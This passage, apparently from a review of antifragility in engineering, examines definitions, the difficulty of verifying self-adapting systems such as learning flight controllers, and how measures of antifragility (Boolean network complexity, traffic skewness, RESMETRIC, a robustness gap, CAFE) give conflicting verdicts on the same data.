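The definition describes a form of improvement after shocks, but it has two loopholes. It uses "≤", so a system whose rating, Q, never changes also qualifies. Q also combines how well the system meets its requirements with how confident the engineers are in that assessment, so more thorough testing could raise the score of a system that handles shocks exactly as before. In one deliberately simple illustration, a system that seems to meet both of its requirements scores 0.6 because confidence is low, while another that meets only one scores 0.665 because confidence is high.

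Grassi and colleagues also describe how to build such a system in three layers. The lowest makes quick repairs to single components, and the middle applies prepared plans to the whole system. The top layer learns, and it provokes changes to learn from, for example through chaos engineering. Jones's resonators would fit in the lower layers. Most of the existing designs that Grassi and colleagues reviewed can learn but do not provoke changes.

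One experiment measured how long learning takes in simulated networks where only about 65 percent of machines were healthy on average. A program removed connections one at a time until at least 95 percent were healthy. This took less than a second for networks of up to 40 machines but about two minutes for 400, and doubling the size multiplied the time by 3.9 to 5.9. Removing connections also slows communication.

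Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar on autonomous systems, which Mirandola helped to organise, were less strict about progress. In the report by Burton and colleagues, the safety group expected an antifragile system to lower its risk and become more useful gradually, "though not necessarily monotonically". This allows for temporary setbacks, which a machine that learns by trial and error will probably have. Another group noted that resilience and antifragility compete with performance. For example, a tightly synchronised railway carries more trains but copes less well with delays than one with a looser timetable.

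### Verifying a system that changes in use

The most serious practical objection to Jones's proposal is that it is hard to show that a system is safe if it changes itself in service. Engineers establish the safety of an aircraft or a medical robot by checking a particular design, and their evidence no longer applies once that design changes. The Dagstuhl participants left "How to maintain safety after changes" as an open question. Adaptation multiplies the behaviours that engineers would have to check, and they also need a way to decide whether a test's outcome was right, which is hard to provide for situations nobody specified. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, also cannot stop when the right action is uncertain, because they have to keep working to stay safe.

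The flight tests show that the worry is justified. While developing Learn-to-Fly, the team found that the modelling program and the control program each worked well alone, but when they ran together the glider's control surfaces sometimes buzzed at high frequency. Making the controller less aggressive did not help. The team eventually fixed the problem by changing the list of mathematical terms from which the modelling program built its model. On the Cessna, two of the five failed trials involved a learned model with the wrong sign, as if the elevator worked backwards.

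One reply is to restrict what the system can learn and keep a way to disengage it. Konatala and colleagues chose their method with verification in mind, picking one with relatively few parameters that engineers could interpret. NASA's racing plane had a switch that returned it to ordinary manual control, which made it much better suited to research than the glider. These measures make experiments safer, but they also reduce the range of surprises the system can adapt to.

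Another approach is to separate learning from operation. Grassi and colleagues suggest provoking changes in a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep synchronised with the real system, because experiments on the real system can threaten safety. Engineers could then supervise the resulting improvements. But they can learn little from a simulator about events its designers never thought to include, which were the events that worried Jones. The group on artificial intelligence at Dagstuhl similarly advised introducing AI step by step, at first perhaps only to analyse data offline, and continuously measuring whether it makes the system more fragile.

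Engineers might also verify how a system changes instead of verifying each resulting design. A Dagstuhl group proposed using control theory, the mathematics of feedback, to check whether the part of a system that manages adaptation reliably brings resilience close to a desired level. If it did, engineers would not need to examine every state the system might reach. The group's framework was only preliminary, and finding an adaptation manager that passes such a check remains a research problem.

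Altreonic, an engineering company, defines the system more broadly. In its summary of a paper on safety engineering, it includes the surrounding processes, the people involved and an independent regulator, and gives aviation as an existing example of an antifragile system. On this view, an industry can learn from accidents while each aircraft keeps a fixed, approved design between updates. A fixed design is much easier to verify, but it prevents the aircraft from learning in flight. Konatala and colleagues want controllers that can adapt within seconds after a fault, because loss of control is a leading cause of accidents in commercial aviation, and changes made to the fleet months after an accident come too late for the aircraft involved.

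## Attempts to measure antifragility in dynamical systems

Engineers trying to make a system antifragile need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. Researchers have proposed several measures and tested most of them on simulated dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to rules. In a simulation, they can run the same system with and without a disturbance, which is rarely possible with a real city or power grid. Most of these researchers started with a system and measured how it responded to disturbances, unlike de Bruijn and colleagues, who built a model to be antifragile.

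Axenie, López-Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Antifragility in complex dynamical systems*, the published version of their review, divide antifragility into three levels:

- Intrinsic antifragility comes from the shape of a system's own response. The London junction, with its steepening delays, is an example of intrinsic fragility.
- Inherited antifragility comes from how a system responds to outside signals, in biology often over generations. A harsh environment kills some members of a population, but genetic variation allows the population as a whole to become fitter.
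- Induced antifragility comes from a controller that pushes a system into the range where it benefits. One example is a robot whose controller builds in extra capacity to cope with faulty sensors and motors.

These levels mix the two meanings of antifragility. The junction's curve concerns gain from variability, while the evolving population improves after shocks. The robot may do neither, because its designers judged it by how closely it followed the desired motion and how quickly it got there, and staying on course despite faults is robustness.

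Axenie and colleagues want researchers to define a system's environment and objectives before judging whether it is antifragile, because the answer depends on what they measure. For example, two traffic controllers may get the same number of cars to their destinations by the end of the evening, while one keeps drivers on the road much longer.

### Random Boolean networks

Pineda, Kim and Gershenson (2018), in *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction*, proposed an antifragility score and tested it on random Boolean networks, simple models of how genes switch one another on and off. Each of a network's N nodes is on or off. At every step, a rule sets each node's next state from the current states of K input nodes. The connections and rules are chosen at random and then stay fixed.

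The number of inputs per node, K, largely determines how such a network behaves. If K is 1, most nodes soon stop changing, and the network is "ordered". If K is 3 or more, most nodes keep changing, and the network is "chaotic". Networks with K = 2 lie on the boundary and are "critical".

To say whether disturbances help, the researchers needed a goal for the network. They chose complexity, which they define as a balance between stability and change. If a node is off for a share p₀ of the steps and on for a share p₁, its entropy is

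−(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁).

This is 0 for a node that never changes and 1 for a node that is on exactly half the time. If E is the average entropy of all the nodes, the network's complexity is

C = 4E(1 − E).

Complexity is 0 if every node is frozen or if every node is on half the time. It reaches its maximum of 1 when E is 0.5, for example when every node spends about 89 percent of its time in one state.

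The researchers then run the same network again from the same starting state, but flip X randomly chosen nodes every O steps, a simple form of fault injection. If C₀ is the complexity without flips and C the complexity with them, the score is

−(C − C₀) × X/(N × O).

The last factor is the share of node states flipped. A negative score means the flips raised complexity and the network is antifragile. A positive score means it is fragile, and a score near zero means it is robust.

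In two examples, the researchers flipped 2 of a network's 20 nodes at every step, a share of 0.1. Dividing the size of each score by this share gives the change in complexity, and a negative score means that complexity rose. A critical network scored −0.0958, a rise of 0.958, while a chaotic network scored 0.0388, a fall of 0.388. Because complexity cannot exceed 1, the critical network must have started at 0.042 or less, which means it was almost frozen before the flips.

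In the main experiment, Pineda and colleagues generated 50 networks of 100 nodes for each value of K from 1 to 5 and ran each network from ten starting states. On average, the ordered networks were the most antifragile. The critical networks were antifragile under small disturbances but became fragile when more than 20 nodes flipped at every step. The chaotic networks were either robust or fragile.

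In a follow-up, *Temporal, structural, and functional heterogeneities extend criticality and antifragility*, López-Díaz, Sánchez-Puig and Gershenson (2022) let nodes differ in their number of connections, how often they update and how strongly they favour one state. This widened the range of conditions in which networks were antifragile, and some networks with K of 3 or 4 became antifragile, but uniform networks still reached the best scores.

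The success of ordered networks depends a lot on the choice of complexity as the goal. In sample runs without disturbances, López-Díaz and colleagues found a complexity of 0.05 for an ordered network (K = 1), 0.87 for a critical one (K = 2) and 0.31 for a chaotic one (K = 5). Disturbances can raise the ordered network's complexity because it starts near zero, while the critical network is already near the maximum. The chaotic network already changes too much, so extra noise moves it further from the balance between change and stability. Pineda and colleagues say they chose this goal "arbitrarily" and that other systems may call for a different one, such as performance or fitness.

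Even a network that has no activity of its own can get an excellent score. Suppose a network has 20 nodes and its rules always switch them off at the next step. Left alone, it never changes, so its complexity is 0. If a researcher flips two random nodes at every step, each node is on about a tenth of the time, which gives an average entropy of about 0.47 and a complexity close to 1. The score is about −0.1, slightly better than that of the published antifragile example, although all of the activity comes from the flips.

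The formula also affects the researchers' findings about disturbance frequency. They report that networks are robust to rare disturbances, even when each one flips 40 of the 100 nodes. But flipping 40 nodes once every 50 steps gives a share of only 0.008, so the score must lie between −0.008 and 0.008 however much the complexity changes.

Pineda and colleagues also scored seven published models of biological systems. When they flipped nodes at every step, only four were clearly antifragile: the models of immune T cells, the mammalian cell cycle, heart development and metabolism in the gut microbiome. Models of cell-death signalling and tumour invasion were robust to some sizes of disturbance and fragile to others, and a model of the plant cell cycle was fragile. The researchers describe all seven as antifragile, but this is true only in that each had a negative score at some combination of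 disturbance size and frequency.

The T-cell model was the most antifragile, and Pineda and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure captures how an immune system benefits from germs. However, exposure strengthens an immune system by changing it, while these networks keep the same connections and rules throughout. So the score can detect a benefit during the disturbances but not improvement after them.

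### Traffic control under growing disruption

Drivers' time is a less arbitrary goal than complexity. *Antifragile perimeter control* (Sun, Makridis and colleagues, 2024) simulated traffic in a city centre and the area around it. As cars enter a district, the number of trips completed per minute rises until the number of cars reaches a critical level, then falls until the district is gridlocked. Perimeter control uses traffic lights at the boundary to keep the number of cars in the centre below that level.

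The new controller uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Sun and colleagues gave it data on how quickly the number of cars is changing and whether that change is speeding up, and added a reward for keeping the count somewhat below the critical number. They compared it with an earlier reinforcement-learning controller and with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the traffic. In tests where the roads lost capacity, they also compared it with a version of model predictive control that estimates the size of the loss.

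Each run had 75 episodes of three simulated hours. Traffic was normal for the first 50, and the disruption grew steadily over the last 25. One set of tests added up to 12,000 vehicles, about a third of normal demand, and another gradually reduced the capacity of the city centre's roads. At the highest level of extra demand, the new controller cut the total time spent on the roads by 27.6 percent compared with the earlier learning controller, while model predictive control cut it by 13.0 percent. At the greatest loss of capacity, the new controller cut it by 41.9 percent, and the version of model predictive control that estimates the loss cut it by 31.6 percent. Total time under the new controller was therefore about 17 percent lower than under the better conventional method in the first case and 15 percent lower in the second.

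To measure antifragility, the researchers calculated the skewness of the total times in the 25 disrupted episodes. This is the average of

((time − mean)/standard deviation)³.

Because the disruption grows in equal steps, a straight-line response has zero skewness. If losses accelerate, a few very bad episodes make the skewness positive, which indicates fragility. Negative skewness indicates antifragility. For example, times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a skewness of 0, while times of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 have a skewness of 0.47.

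Under extra demand, the new controller's final skewness was 0.43, compared with 0.84 for the earlier learning controller and 0.86 for model predictive control. Under capacity losses, it was 0.54 (the paper's conclusion gives 0.46), compared with about 1 for the other two. All the values are positive, so every controller was fragile by the study's standard.

Sun and colleagues accordingly claim only that their controller is more antifragile than the others. They cite a 2026 paper by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. *The fragile nature of road transportation networks* proves mathematically that urban road networks are fragile, with losses that grow exponentially as disruptions grow linearly. Fully antifragile traffic control may therefore be impossible. A controller that makes losses grow less steeply is useful, but losses still increase with every added disruption.

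*Antifragility of stochastic transport on networks with damage* (2024), a study of random walks on networks, cites simulations of uncoordinated drivers in which blocking certain streets partly improved traffic across the city. This is compatible with the proof if closing a particular street and adding thousands of cars count as different kinds of stress. Flowerday and colleagues point out that the same system can be antifragile to one kind of disturbance and fragile to another.

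Skewness can also make a controller look better when it fails completely. Once the city is gridlocked, total time rises only linearly, so skewness starts to fall. In a test with randomly varying losses of capacity, the earlier learning controller's skewness fell from 0.96 to 0.75 as the network jammed, almost matching the new controller's 0.73, even though the new controller's total time was 28.1 percent lower at the end.

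It is also unclear how much the learning controllers benefited from earlier shocks. They kept training during the disrupted episodes, and the researchers tested them on each new level of disruption before training them on it. But because disruption and experience increased together, a flatter curve could mean that the new controller already handled large disruptions well, or that it had learned from smaller ones. Repeating the same disruptions with learning switched off after episode 50 would separate the two explanations.

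Removing the reward for spare room raised the total time at the worst loss of capacity by only about 3 percent, so most of the 41.9 percent gain came from other changes, such as adding information about how quickly traffic was building up.

Those headline results also assume perfect data on where cars are heading, which cities do not have. When both learning controllers used only data a city could realistically collect, the largest gain under extra demand fell to 8.4 percent. Their average skewness was almost the same, at 0.39 for the new controller and 0.41 for the earlier one. The new controller also did best in a simulation based on Zurich's roads and ten peaks in the city's recorded traffic, the largest of which was 24.5 percent above the previous year's average.

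### Improvement over repeated shocks

Researchers have to compare a system's responses at different times to detect improvement after shocks. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents software that does this using only a record of the system's performance. The program finds each dip in performance and calculates measures of resilience, such as the lowest level reached, the speed of recovery and the level regained. It then calculates an antifragility score from how these measures change between dips. The score is 0 if resilience falls every time, between 0 and 1 if it both rises and falls, and 1 or more if it never falls.

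Koenig and colleagues tried the program on four machine-learning models that identify gases in a pipeline while the sensors slowly degrade. Three models stayed above 80 percent accuracy until near the end. The fourth, which was never updated after its initial training, was always below 80 percent and got worse over time, yet it had the highest antifragility score. One of the other three, designed for lifelong learning, had the lowest score, although it was among the most accurate.

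When the researchers then switched to another method of finding dips, the score of the model that never updated almost doubled. Two of the others scored 0, and the lifelong learner got no score because it had only one dip.

One reason for such results is that the score depends on changes in resilience and ignores its level. A model whose accuracy falls to 40, 45 and then 50 percent in successive dips scores as improving, while one that falls to 95, 94 and then 93 percent scores as getting worse. More seriously, a model that never updates cannot learn from shocks, so any improvement in its record must come from changes in the data or the shocks. Koenig and colleagues conclude that this simple approach may not fully capture antifragility.

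Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper on AI safety, propose a measure that does take the level of performance into account. They argue that passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence of long-term safety, because threats change. For example, people often find ways around a language model's safeguards within days of an update. Jin and Lee define a "robustness gap", which in simplified form is

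Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(πₜ).

Here V is how well a policy, or rule for choosing actions, works in the real world. The best possible policy is π*, and πₜ is the one that looks best under the imperfect model of the world in use at time t. A system is antifragile if the gap between V(π*) and V(πₜ), averaged over all periods so far, keeps falling, aside from random fluctuations, and fragile if it keeps rising.

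Because this is a running average, it can keep falling even when the gap grows. If the gap is 10, then 2, then 4, the average goes from 10 to 6 to 5.3, so the system still counts as antifragile although its gap has just doubled. The definition also doesn't require shocks to cause the improvement, so a system that improved through routine retraining in a quiet period would qualify.

Jin and Lee contrast their measure with that of Taleb and Douady, which does not follow a system as it learns. They acknowledge that theirs is hard to apply. Nobody knows the best possible policy for the real world, so researchers may have to use the best model they can build as the standard of comparison. Disasters are also too rare to provide much data, so Jin and Lee suggest simulating extreme events.

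*When Stress Becomes Signal* presents CAFE, a framework for an earlier stage, before a system has learned anything. The researchers wrote 50 clean questions about banking risk and 500 harder versions with contradictions, excess detail, ambiguity and outdated information. They used these to test five ways of organising language-model agents. An automatic judge rated the answers, and average quality fell by 31.8 to 35.4 percent on the harder versions across the five systems.

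CAFE uses the judge's ratings to estimate how much stress each system effectively faced, then compares the spread of these estimates with the spread of the stress the researchers applied. If the estimates are more spread out, the system is "antifragility-compatible", on the theory that varied responses would give a later learning mechanism more to learn from. All five systems qualified. The one that combined three independent analysts' answers had both the largest increase in spread and the largest fall in quality, which CAFE doesn't count as evidence for or against antifragility.

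The experiment had no learning mechanism, so it cannot show whether the extra spread would lead to better answers. Some of the spread may also be noise. CAFE's estimates rely on a statistical model that, on average, explains less than half of the variation in the judge's ratings, and random errors in those ratings could make the estimates more spread out. Running CAFE on simulated ratings with the same amount of noise but no real change in spread could test this.

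### Different verdicts on one system

These measures can disagree even when applied to the same data. Suppose a city's drains face storms of size 1, 2 and 3, in that order, every year. In the first year the storms cause damage of 1, 4 and 9. Engineers then widen some pipes, and in the second year the damage falls by 20 percent, to 0.8, 3.2 and 7.2.

The drains are fragile in both years by the up-and-down test. In the second year, for example, alternating storms of sizes 1 and 3 cause average damage of 4, while steady storms of size 2 cause 3.2. The skewness is 0.29 in both years, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the 20 percent improvement. A score like that of Pineda and colleagues, with low damage as the goal, would also be unfavourable, because the city would be better off with no storms.

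The robustness gap leads to the opposite conclusion. If the best possible drains would prevent all damage, the average gap falls from 4.67 after the first year to 4.2 after the second, so the drains are antifragile. The result from RESMETRIC would depend on which storms it compared. Within a single year, each storm does more harm than the last, so the drains seem to be getting worse although they haven't changed. Comparing each storm with one of the same size a year later shows an improvement every time.

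Flowerday and colleagues count a system as antifragile only if it both gains from variability and improves after shocks, so the drains do not qualify. They also propose a single score, a weighted average of four components: gain from variability, improvement after shocks, reduction in susceptibility and reduction in recovery time. This average could hide the drains' loss from variability if the other three components improved enough. Reporting the components separately is more informative.

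Comparing the old and new drains under the same storm would give the most direct evidence of improvement, but a city has only one drainage system and cannot repeat a storm. Flowerday and colleagues note that testing both versions of a system is often infeasible for this reason, unless engineers have a digital twin, a separate control system or a change they can reverse.
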